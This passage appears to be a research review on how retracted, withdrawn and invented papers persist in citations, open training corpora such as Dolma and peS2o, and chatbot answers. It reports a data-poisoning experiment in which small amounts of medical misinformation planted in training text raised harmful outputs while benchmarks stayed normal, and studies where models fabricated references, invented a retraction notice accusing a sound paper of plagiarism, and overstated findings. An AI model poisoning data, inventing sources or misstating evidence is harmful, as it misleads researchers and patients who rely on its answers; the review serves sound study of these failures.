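The last three rows are especially relevant to AI safety. Computer science publishers rarely cite wrong data, analysis or results as the reason for a retraction. Such errors may lead to more retractions than the table suggests, since over half of the notices give almost no explanation. Still, retraction in this field seems mainly to remove fake papers and papers from corrupted conferences. It does much less to correct honest experiments with mistaken conclusions, so the absence of a retraction is not a sign that a computer science result has held up.

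Computer scientists also continue to cite retracted papers. Shepperd and Yousefi sampled 120 retracted papers, including 25 review articles, and found that 76 were cited in the year after retraction or later. These citations totaled 672, with a median of two per paper and a maximum of 82. Shepperd and Yousefi did not check how many of the citing authors mentioned the retraction.

Unlabeled copies may be part of the cause. Only 98 of the 120 papers had a publicly available version clearly marked as retracted. Google Scholar typically listed three versions of a paper, and as many as 18, including copies in university archives and on arXiv. When a publisher marks its own version, the others often remain unmarked.

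### Withdrawals from arXiv

Authors withdraw preprints for error much more often than retraction records suggest, so a study that starts from a retraction database will miss nearly all arXiv withdrawals. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used an existing collection of papers withdrawn from arXiv by September 2024. The most common category was critical error, with 6,018 candidate cases. The computer science retraction records that Shepperd and Yousefi examined included only 15 preprints.

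Many withdrawal comments don't clearly explain what went wrong. Zhang and Abernethy used a language model to pick out the comments that clearly specified an error, and it selected 2,190 of the 6,018 (36%). The only explanation in a typical vague comment is that the paper contained "some mistakes."

They then removed unsuitable cases, including those where a reader could not have found the error in the manuscript. Of the 1,225 that remained, about half were in mathematics and 19% in computer science. These shares do not show how common mistakes are in each field. The filter excluded errors such as bugs in code, which are common in experimental AI research and caused the false figures for the Sabre defense.

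A withdrawn preprint may still be correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a search of about 2,600 withdrawn mathematics papers that found 33 with comments indicating that someone else had already proved the result. The true number could be higher, because the search relied on set phrases such as "result was already known". These withdrawals may concern only who deserves credit for the theorem.

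### What carries over to AI safety

Some of this evidence should apply to AI safety because it concerns ordinary habits of research. Authors copy references from other papers, work from saved PDFs and seldom check whether a source has been retracted since they first read it. AI researchers have no obvious protection against these habits. They may be more likely to cite retracted work than medical researchers, who can rely on PubMed to label retracted papers.

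The finding that publicity matters probably applies here too, since few readers of an obscure preprint would hear about a failed re-test. The evidence on proportional losses is too weak to estimate the size of this difference.

These percentages do not apply to AI safety. The 5.4% figure measures how often biomedical authors mention a formal notice, and most weak AI safety results never receive one. Authors may also cite a broken defense as an example of failure, as with defensive distillation, so citations that acknowledge the problem could be much more common than in medicine.

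The fall in citations after retraction is equally hard to apply to AI research. If a formal retraction notice cuts a paper's citations by a little more than half, a re-test that the original paper doesn't link to might cut them by less. But AI researchers often compare new defenses with recent ones, so an old defense may lose citations quickly even if nobody shows that it failed.

Researchers could measure this without waiting for retractions by using the publication date of a re-test in place of the date of a retraction notice. They could match each broken defense to others from the same conference and year with similar citation counts. They would then have to read the later citations and record whether each one presents the defense as working, mentions the re-test or only names the method. Some of the comparison defenses would be just as weak but untested, so the study would measure the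 effect of publishing a failure, not the effect of the original result being wrong.

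## What audits find in training data

Researchers need access to a language model's training text to find out which papers it learned from, because citation records cannot show this. Few developers publish that text. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organization in Seattle, publishes its training text and documents how it prepares it, so outsiders can trace a paper from a journal or preprint server into a model's training data.

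### From paper to training text

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the institute's corpora, which contains about three trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Most come from web pages, and about 2% come from peS2o, a dataset of 38.8 million academic papers. The average document in peS2o has about 1,300 words, so many are probably only abstracts.

Developers start by collecting documents. The papers in peS2o come from a larger collection that Lo, Wang and colleagues describe in *S2ORC* (2020). That collection draws on hundreds of publishers and archives, and its papers still have metadata, such as venue and date, and links to the papers they cite. Developers also get papers from the web. Dolma includes 25 snapshots from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. The websites of two scientific publishers, Nature and Frontiers, are among the three that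 contribute the most text.

A program called Grobid then extracts the text of each S2ORC paper and divides it into labeled parts, which the makers of peS2o turn into plain text. Nearly all the reference lists are lost in the process. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked 3,001 papers in peS2o and found a references section in only three. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) describes deleting references and web addresses from a medical corpus on purpose. If an author wrote that a defense works and cited "[12]", the training text no longer shows which source that was.

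Next, developers filter out text they consider unsuitable. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a newer open corpus, reports that peS2o excludes papers that are too short, are not in English, or have scanning errors or incorrect metadata. Soldaini and colleagues apply other rules to web pages, such as a minimum of 50 words and a limit on symbols. Developers usually call these rules "quality filters", a name Soldaini and colleagues consider inappropriate. The rules do not test whether a document's claims are true.

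A minimum length for documents can remove a retraction notice from training data but keep the retracted paper. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) discarded every document smaller than 8 kilobytes, or roughly 1,300 words, from its scientific corpus to remove spam and fragments. Most retraction notices are much shorter than that, so this rule would usually discard the notice and keep the paper.

Developers also remove duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a later model family from the Allen Institute and its corpus, Dolma 3, reports that this step cut the number of web pages from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. From each group of nearly identical pages, the developers kept the one collected most recently. A retraction banner on a publisher's page may therefore survive only if that page was collected more recently than any unmarked copies on other sites. This step does not remove articles that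 repeat a claim in different words.

Finally, developers decide how much of each source to use, and they often repeat sources that improve a model's test scores. Academic PDFs are 10% of the text available for Dolma 3 but 14% of the training mix, and the mix includes arXiv text about 2.4 times. Weak papers in these sources get the same extra weight as sound ones.

| Detail | Where it drops out on the way to peS2o | How an auditor could recover it |
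|---|---|---|
| Venue and date | Conversion to plain text, unless the paper's own text mentions them | Dolma keeps each paper's Semantic Scholar ID, which leads to its record |
| References | Conversion to plain text | Look up the paper in S2ORC |
| Retraction status | No documented step looks it up | Match the paper to a retraction database |

Some datasets keep details such as the date in a separate field beside the text, but developers normally train models on the text alone.

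Dolma 3 does not use peS2o. Its developers collected 238 million PDFs, starting from academic sites and paper repositories, and kept 108 million. The documents they removed included duplicates, spam, files with sensitive personal information and files made up largely of tables or numbers. They do not mention checking a paper's venue or whether a journal had retracted it. They stopped collecting in December 2024, the month after the MIT preprint on AI and materials science appeared and five months before MIT disowned it. Dolma 3 could therefore contain the preprint but not MIT's announcement.

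Computing is probably not the main obstacle to checking training data for retracted papers. The Dolma 3 team ran a language model on the first page of each of about 156 million PDFs to find personal information. The Common Pile team used metadata to check the licenses of individual papers. Matching titles to a list of retractions should take much less computing than running a language model.

Other new datasets preserve more of a paper's structure. A blog post by Common Crawl describes SciLaD, which offers more than 35 million publications as structured XML files, a format that can hold references and publication details separately from the main text. Developers could still lose this information if they convert the files to plain text for training.

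### Retracted papers in peS2o

Gracia used the Retraction Watch database to search peS2o for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. He included only papers with a unique title of at least 30 characters, matched them by title and year, and found 12,651 matches. After allowing for false matches, he estimates that peS2o contains about 12,200 of the retracted papers, roughly a third of those he searched for. The share was 48% in health and biology, which implies about 17% across all other fields combined.

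These papers make up only about one in 3,200 documents in peS2o. But the information needed to flag them was already public when Soldaini and colleagues downloaded peS2o in June 2023, at least six months after the latest of these retractions.

Gracia found no mention of the retraction anywhere in peS2o for 115 (79%) of a sample of 145 correctly matched papers. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is between about 72% and 85%. If the sample is representative, about 9,700 retracted papers are in peS2o without any warning. The figure does not cover the rest of Dolma, where news articles and other web pages may mention some of the retractions.

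The retraction notices for the 12,651 matches give these reasons, among others:

| Reason | Share of matches |
|---|---|
| Errors or unreliable results | 27% |
| Paper mill or manipulated peer review | 22% |
| Duplicated or manipulated images | 17% |
| Plagiarism | 11% |
| Duplicate publication | 10% |
| Falsified or fabricated data | 7% |

A notice can list several reasons, so the shares overlap. Gracia calculated them after the main analysis. The reasons include plagiarism and duplicate publication, so the total is not a count of false findings.

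Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, did nearly all the reading behind these figures. It judged the cases, and separate sessions of the same model checked its judgments, so the checks may have repeated any systematic mistakes. The only human reviewer, an anonymous law student, looked at some legal examples and a few other items, but not at the retraction matches.

The matching method also failed its first check. Gracia typically required 27 of 30 sampled cases to be correct, and only 25 (83%) were. He kept the method and measured its accuracy on 150 new matches, of which 145 (97%) were correct. This difference is larger than chance would usually produce, and he does not explain it. Even at 83% accuracy, peS2o would contain about 10,500 of the retracted papers. The true number could be higher than his estimate because the search would miss papers whose titles differed between the two databases.

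Six of the study's controls failed. One was for a count of papers in peS2o that cite retracted work, which could not be done because the reference lists were missing. Gracia used OpenAlex instead and found later citations to 53% of a sample of retracted papers.

Gracia has a commercial reason to show that uncorrected errors are common, because he co-founded Loxyn, a French company that develops the measurement tool he used in the audit and products for managing company knowledge. In his favor, he recorded his plan for the retraction count before he had results, reported the failed controls and published the data and scripts. Another team could settle most of the doubts about the main figure by having people check a few hundred matches.

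Gracia found similar problems outside science. In a dataset of European Union laws, 1,989 of the 2,082 passages he could test (95.5%) still had the wording from before an official correction. In 46 of a random sample of 100, the correction changed something substantial, such as a figure or the scope of a rule. For example, one directive's French text required companies to keep certain records for at least one year, but the corrected text required two. The 95.5% figure depends on a search rule that Gracia changed after it failed its first check.

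Uncorrected text was much less common in general web data. Gracia found copies of 124 of 1,764 legal errors (7.0%) in one web corpus, and copies of 60 of 2,321 errors in internet standards (2.6%) in a sample of another. Part of the gap may come from the method, since he looked for legal errors in the exact law they came from but had to search millions of web pages for copies. Both web figures are minimums, though the count for internet standards falls from 60 to two under a stricter rule about dates.

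A corpus can contain an error without passing it on to a model. To test for an effect, Gracia compared a model trained on a legal collection that includes the uncorrected EU laws with the general model it was built from. He predicted that the legal model would favor the uncorrected wording at least five percentage points more often. Across 1,602 pairs of passages, the legal model favored that wording 53.0% of the time and the general model 54.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. In a separate test, five chat models often gave the uncorrected version of a law, and most improved greatly when the prompt labeled each version with its date. Gracia acknowledges that he has not shown that their answers come from the datasets he measured. His comparison of the legal and general models included only one legal model and no retracted papers, so retracted papers in peS2o could still affect a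 model's answers.

### Papers from predatory journals

The evidence on predatory journals comes from an older kind of medical AI that draws on databases of facts extracted from papers. Saini and Saxena (2022), in *Predatory Medicine*, found 47,051 papers from suspected predatory journals in PubMed, about 0.15% of its records. Of these, 44,665 were also in a PubMed-derived database that supplies data to a tool for finding new uses for existing drugs.

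Saini and Saxena relied on lists of suspect journals, though experts do not agree on a definition of "predatory". Their count is still useful because PubMed is more selective than a web crawl, and it still included papers from these journals. The count was fairly easy to make because PubMed records the journal for each paper. An auditor working with a corpus of plain text would first have to work out where each paper was published.

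### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

False claims are hard to trace through a corpus because people can word them in many ways. A distinctive nonsense phrase is easier to trace. One example is "vegetative electron microscopy", which does not exist, although scanning electron microscopy is a common way to make images of very small things.

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The pages were printed in columns, and digitization joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested this origin for one of the papers, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*.

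The phrase also seems to have a second origin. It appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. Reviewers and editors at several journals had let it through. Springer Nature retracted one of the papers in 2024, citing compromised peer review and nonstandard phrases among other concerns. Elsevier first defended the wording in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", then issued a correction.

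To find out whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Based on what is known about each model's training data, the researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

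This conclusion is reasonable but not certain. GPT-3 was also far larger than the two earlier models, so it may have memorized rare phrases better. Completing a passage also does not prove that a model was trained on that exact passage. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of passages that models could still complete after matching text was removed from their training data. Some of these are easy to predict, such as a list of numbered articles. A nonsense phrase is much harder to guess, so it was probably in GPT-3's training data, but the completions do not show whether it came from a scanned paper or a later one.

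It is less clear whether models then put the phrase into new papers. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, which fits that explanation, and Magazinov suspects that an AI model produced text that a network of fraudulent authors then copied. But the Iranian papers of 2017 and 2019 predate GPT-3, and authors could have copied the phrase from each other without using a model. The retracted paper matched an advertisement selling authorship, which suggests a paper mill but not necessarily AI.

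Developers could delete every document that contains the phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also delete articles explaining the mistake. Filtering out mentions of a failed AI defense would cause the same problem, since a good re-test has to name the defense and usually repeats the original figure.

### Closed corpora and AI safety papers

The leading AI companies do not publish their training corpora. In 2024, Soldaini and colleagues reported that the makers of proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their data, and that the makers of the strongest open-weight models did not share theirs. Dolma's developers followed known industry practice as far as they could, so the companies' corpora probably contain many of the same papers as Dolma. But the companies may also license journal articles or remove retracted papers without announcing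 it.

These audits do not count weak AI safety papers, even in open corpora. Gracia's method depends on a list of retractions, and hardly any weak AI safety papers would be on it. An auditor could instead start from re-tests, such as the 2018 and 2020 studies of image classifiers. For each defense that failed, the auditor could search Dolma 3 for the original paper, the re-test and any later document that mentions either. Many of these papers are on arXiv, so the corpus may well contain both the claim and its refutation. It would be more useful to count how often other documents repeat each one.

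Withdrawn preprints would be easier to count, because an auditor could start from the collection of withdrawn arXiv papers that Zhang and Abernethy used. The separate set of arXiv papers in Dolma 3 ends in April 2023. If an author posted a paper before then and withdrew it later, Dolma 3 may contain the full text with no sign of the withdrawal.

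## Tests of AI tools on retracted, invented and ordinary papers

To learn how retracted or invented papers affect models' answers, some researchers have published false claims and looked for them in chatbots' answers. Others have asked models about retracted papers, or checked the references that models supply for ordinary writing. Nearly all of this work concerns medicine, and none of the studies described here looked specifically at AI safety papers.

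### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania. Blue light from screens supposedly caused it, and the symptoms were supposedly sore eyes and pink eyelids. The team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The first post appeared on March 16, and the preprints on April 26 and May 6.

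Chatbots soon repeated the invention. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT discussed whether users' symptoms matched the disease. Perplexity, an AI search tool, gave a prevalence of one person in 90,000, as NDTV's *Researchers invented a fake eye condition* reports. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, but others were to questions that mentioned only discolored eyelids and blue light.

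In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, however, Osmanovic Thunström explains that when she described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested ordinary possibilities such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the invented disease, only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens and blue light. A real patient would probably have needed a long conversation to get the same diagnosis.

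The team had written warnings into the preprints. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), calls its participants "made-up" three times and credits its funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, "for its work in advanced trickery". The science is also wrong. It defines blue light as wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometers, which run from green to red, and reports results for skin types Q and Z on a scale that has only types I to VI.

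Anyone who read the full text should have noticed that something was wrong, but the problems are much less obvious in the abstract. It contains the two scientific errors but none of the jokes, and it doesn't mention that the participants are made up. The only other hint is the phrase "r-BS design" in the title. Three of the preprint's nine references, dated 2023 or 2024, also have "bixonimania" in their titles. They can't be real, because the team had just invented the disease, but they make it look as if other researchers were already studying it. Smithsonian magazine reports that at least one of the preprints contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up", but the second preprint does not.

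The second preprint is the one that was cited in a journal article. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. One sentence of their discussion cites the preprint and describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition. The study had no data on bixonimania, so this is a small case of what Greenberg called amplification. The paper appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, whose reviewers evidently missed the problem with the reference.

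Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the disease seem more real to language models. That is plausible, but chatbots had been repeating the claim for seven months when the paper came out, and she does not describe comparing their answers before and after it.

*Cureus* retracted the paper on March 30, 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editors lost confidence in the work's accuracy or provenance because it contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. The notice does not identify any error in the data on the 250 patients, so it does not show whether the study's main findings are right.

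Nature published Chris Stokel-Walker's report on the experiment on April 7. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for 23 months. Its page is now headed *Withdrawn* and cites "fabricated and non-authentic content".

Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after the Nature report. This is weak evidence that their makers fixed the underlying problem, because a web search for "bixonimania" now returns articles about the hoax, and a chatbot could repeat those just as it once repeated the preprints. A better test would use a second invented disease that no journalist had written about.

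### Training, retrieval and the prompt

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show students how text passes from the web into a language model. The route she had in mind was Common Crawl, although she expected some filter to keep the preprints out. She also points out that chatbots now search the web as they answer, and the experiment cannot show which route the text took. To find out, the team would have had to ask the same questions with web search switched off, or look for the word in a model's training corpus.

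The dates suggest that the earliest answers came from retrieval. Developers usually stop collecting training text months before they release a model. For example, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) note in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* that GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024 but has a training cutoff of October 1, 2023. A chatbot in April 2024 is therefore very unlikely to have learned in training a word that first appeared online in mid-March. Copilot was also part of Microsoft's search engine, and Perplexity is built around web search. Answers from 2025 onward could have come from either training or retrieval.

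The dates also raise doubts about the role of the preprints, although Osmanovic Thunström was surprised by how seriously the chatbots seemed to take them. The first preprint was online for only the last few days of April and the second did not exist yet, so the blog posts may have been enough on their own.

It is also hard to say what a chatbot should have done. People sometimes ask about real diseases so new or rare that a search may return only a handful of documents. A chatbot that refused to repeat anything with so little support would fail these users. In this case, a chatbot could reasonably have said that the only sources were two blog posts and an unreviewed preprint.

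Researchers can isolate the effect of training by changing the training text themselves. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public training corpus, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. In one test, described in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, and the models produced 4.8% more harmful content. They also compared the altered medical topics with unaltered control topics.

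The altered models did as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on the original text, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the problem.

This is much better evidence than bixonimania that false text can affect a model through training, because the researchers controlled what the models learned from. But it doesn't show that one bad paper would have the same effect. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, all written to mislead about a few chosen topics, while bixonimania had two blog posts and two short preprints. The experiment is closer to a false claim repeated in hundreds of articles. It also simulated a deliberate attack, whereas most weak research results are honest mistakes whose authors mention at least some of their limits.

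A third approach is to put the false claim in the prompt, which resembles retrieval. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues that used 3.4 million prompts on 20 models. The prompts drew on hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 scenarios that clinicians had approved. The models' safeguards could not reliably separate true claims from invented ones written in familiar clinical language. A preprint on a failed AI defense also uses the normal language of its field, so its style gives no sign of the failure.

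### Whether models recognize retracted papers

Retracted papers make a more realistic test than invented ones, since their authors usually meant readers to believe them. Thelwall and colleagues chose the retracted or otherwise seriously concerning papers that had received the most attention in the news, on social media and on Wikipedia. A model should have had the best chance of learning about them. In September 2024, they gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 of these papers and asked it to rate each one's quality 30 times.

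None of the model's 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model gave 190 of the papers average scores close to "internationally excellent" or better. It rated the other 27 lower, mostly for ordinary weaknesses, and described the topics of five of these as controversial.

The researchers did not ask whether the papers had been retracted, because a typical user would not ask. This makes the test realistic but limits what it can show about the model's knowledge, since the model may have learned of some retractions and not mentioned them. About a fifth of the 217 papers also had not been retracted and had only a correction or some other concern.

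In a second test, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive. Only 1% called a claim false, according to Khedkar in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. The researchers had left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, so most of the claims had probably lost their main support, though some may still have been true. The study would be easier to interpret if it had included similar claims from sound papers, because a model that agrees with most scientific statements would give much the same answers.

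Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models without web access whether papers had been retracted. The models were GPT OSS 120B from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B from Google and DeepSeek R1 70B. He used 161 of the papers from the earlier study, all retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. GPT OSS identified 29 of them as retracted (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%).

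All three models picked out the same 14 papers as retracted, although chance would have produced less than one such match. They had evidently learned something about a few of the best-known cases. But even when they were right that a paper had been retracted, their explanations were usually wrong. For a retracted paper on superconductivity, Gemma gave data fabrication as the reason. According to the journal's notice, the paper did not accurately describe the materials, the measurements or the processing of the data.

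The models may have had information about retractions that their answers did not show. When they answered that a paper had not been retracted, they often explained that its title and abstract did not mention a retraction. They seem to have treated the question as being about the supplied text, so a different prompt might have produced better answers.

To measure false alarms, Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals. Given the full texts, the models wrongly called a paper retracted 55 times in about 49,000 usable answers, or 0.11%. Almost half of the queries produced no usable answer. Given only titles and abstracts, the models made 28 such mistakes in about 48,800 usable answers. In one case, a model wrote a detailed retraction notice that included accusations of plagiarism, for a paper with no such problem.

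Given titles and abstracts, the three models together flagged 15% of the retracted papers and less than 0.06% of the others. An answer that a paper has been retracted is therefore strong evidence that it has, with a likelihood ratio of more than 200. The opposite answer, with a ratio of about 0.85, is very weak evidence that it has not.

When retractions are rare, most of a model's alarms can be false even if it flags retracted papers far more often than sound ones. Suppose a user checks 100,000 papers, 100 of which have been retracted. At these rates, a model would flag about 15 of the retracted papers and 57 of the sound ones, so about four in five alarms would be false. Thelwall suggests that users can safely ignore the alarms, but a flagged paper is still far more likely to have been retracted than an unflagged one, and looking it up takes very little time.

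The comparison also probably overstates how well the models tell papers apart, because the retracted papers were famous and most of the others were not. A model could do well by associating fame with retraction.

Konradin Metze and colleagues ran a harder test, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with one of the world's highest retraction counts. Another fifty were his unretracted papers, and the rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged as retracted almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes.

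The likelihood ratio for one of Boldt's papers was therefore less than 3. The chatbots seem to have relied partly on his reputation, which is a reasonable basis for suspicion but doesn't show which papers were retracted. When the researchers repeated the test with seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had changed, and the chatbots now described some papers as possibly retracted or worth checking.

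Thelwall also asked his three models whether papers contained "clear errors" in their methods. The models reported such errors in most of the papers, and Gemma did so for at least 97% of each journal's papers. Thelwall checked 30 of the articles by hand and found only two plausible cases, both too complex for him to be sure. These models would therefore have been of little use for screening preprints for weak results.

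### Tools that search the literature

Chatbots with web access should do better, because they can look up retraction notices. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the free versions of six general chatbots and three tools made for researchers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*). They used 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and five of the most recent.

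For each paper, they asked five questions. They asked for an overview of the paper's topic, a list of relevant articles on that topic, and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether the paper had been retracted and why. A tool passed for a given paper only if it answered all five questions correctly.

| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers that appeared in topic answers without a warning |
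|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

The test used only 15 papers, so the differences among the general chatbots mean little. The gap between them and the three research tools is harder to attribute to chance, and a researcher would have expected the specialized tools to be more reliable. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of these tools rely on their own databases, which may not include new retraction notices. They did not test this explanation.

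An answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong, although it would have warned most readers. On the topic questions, a tool got credit for leaving the paper out for any reason, including a poor search, so the low numbers in the last column may make some tools look more careful than they are.

The tools were also inconsistent. Labenbacher and colleagues asked every question twice, and each tool's two answers to some questions were rated differently. This happened with 2 of 75 questions for ChatGPT 4 and 19 for Consensus. A user who asks once can't tell whether asking again would produce a warning.

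In a smaller study, Gu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, about material from 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. Labenbacher and colleagues cite the same study as finding that ChatGPT used retracted studies without acknowledgment in more than 70% of prompts. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and at least one may be an example of a result changing as people repeat it.

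### References and summaries in everyday use

Most people who use a language model for research want a summary, a list of references or help with a draft, rather than information about retractions. Errors in what the model writes can enter the literature unintentionally. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of writing assistance from a language model. That figure covers every kind of help, including grammar correction, so it does not mean that models chose the references.

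The same researchers had earlier searched PubMed Central and flagged thousands of references that appeared to be fabricated. These had plausible titles and authors, but their identifiers led to unrelated papers. In one paper about urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. The researchers could not tell from published papers which models produce such references or how often, so they then questioned 26 models directly.

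Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews on mental health topics, which contained 176 citations in all. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) reports that 35 of the citations were to papers that do not exist, and that 64 of the other 141 contained errors in details such as the title or date. The remaining 77 citations (44% of the total) were both real and correct.

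A wrong date in a reference makes the paper harder to find but leaves its evidence intact. An invented reference provides no evidence, though anyone who looks for the paper can discover this. The counts of these errors don't show whether the real papers supported the statements that cited them, which takes much longer to check. The *Cureus* paper correctly cited a preprint that anyone could open, and its reviewers still missed the invented disease.

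Even when models recommend real papers, they tend to choose ones that are already highly cited (Algaba and colleagues, 2025). The recommended papers also tend to have fewer authors and shorter titles, according to *What do LLMs know about journal articles*. If people cite what a model recommends, well-known papers will gain still more citations. This could keep a famous AI defense in circulation after it has failed a re-test, since the re-test may have far fewer citations than the original paper. But this preference should also make models less likely to recommend an obscure preprint that nobody has checked.

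Summaries can also turn a sound result into a weak one. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that language models' summaries of scientific papers often state conclusions more broadly than the papers do. For example, a finding about one group of patients may become a general statement about a treatment. Similarly, a short summary of a fixed test of an AI defense may include the percentage of attacks stopped but leave out which attacks the test used.

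### Older tests and newer models

These studies used different methods, but all found that models do not reliably warn users about a paper even when a warning about it exists. GPT-4o mini gave no warnings about famous retracted papers, the three offline models recognized fewer than one in five, and the best tool with web access handled about half of its sample correctly. The samples differ, so these figures do not measure how much web access helps.

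The exact rates are probably out of date. GPT-4o mini was a small, inexpensive model from 2024, Labenbacher and colleagues tested free tools in mid-2025, and the three open-weight models are also from 2025. Newer chatbots search more readily and may invent fewer references, but the newest tests of retraction awareness described here did not include them. Many people still use older models, especially ones they can run on their own computers.

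Models without retrieval will miss any retraction made after their training cutoff, however capable they become. At most, they can recognize that a paper looks doubtful, and Thelwall's test of "clear errors" suggests that 2025 models did this badly.

Better awareness of retractions would solve only a small part of the problem for AI safety. For example, the original paper on defensive distillation appears not to have been retracted, although other researchers broke the defense in 2016. A user who asks about a retraction and is told only that there wasn't one could easily be reassured. A useful answer would also mention the later paper, and none of these studies tested whether models do that.

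## How models weigh sources, and what corrects them

A chatbot that searches the web for information about an AI defense may find the original paper, three articles that repeat its figure and one re-test that contradicts them all. Its answer then depends on how the underlying model weighs these sources. Researchers have studied this by giving models conflicting or unreliable text, mostly in the style of news, reference works or office messages.

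### Preferences among sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. They used invented people, buildings and companies, so that the models could not fall back on what they had learned in training. They made 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and asked a multiple-choice question about it. In one version the tables had no sources. In another, each came from an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. The researchers then calculated:

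source preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, the model's preference for the agency, meaning only this shift in probability, is 20 percentage points.

Eleven of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users, and the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Most of the models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when they had that option, even though the tables were equally plausible and gave them little basis for a choice.

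When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, all 13 models reversed their ranking and favored that table over the government's, an average shift of about 30 points. Two copies from two different users had a similar effect (34 points). But a single table credited to both users shifted the models by only 6 points, so the repeated text mattered far more than the number of people who agreed. Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. In one small model, extra training combined with a prompt about credibility removed almost four-fifths of the effect.

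This is a bad sign for correcting claims such as the 80% ransomware figure, which several articles took from one paper. A search that returns those articles and one criticism could lead a model to the wrong answer, even if the model would rank the critic's site above any one of them. The effect may be weaker in practice, because the experiment used exact copies and real articles use different words. The models also had to answer without reasoning first.

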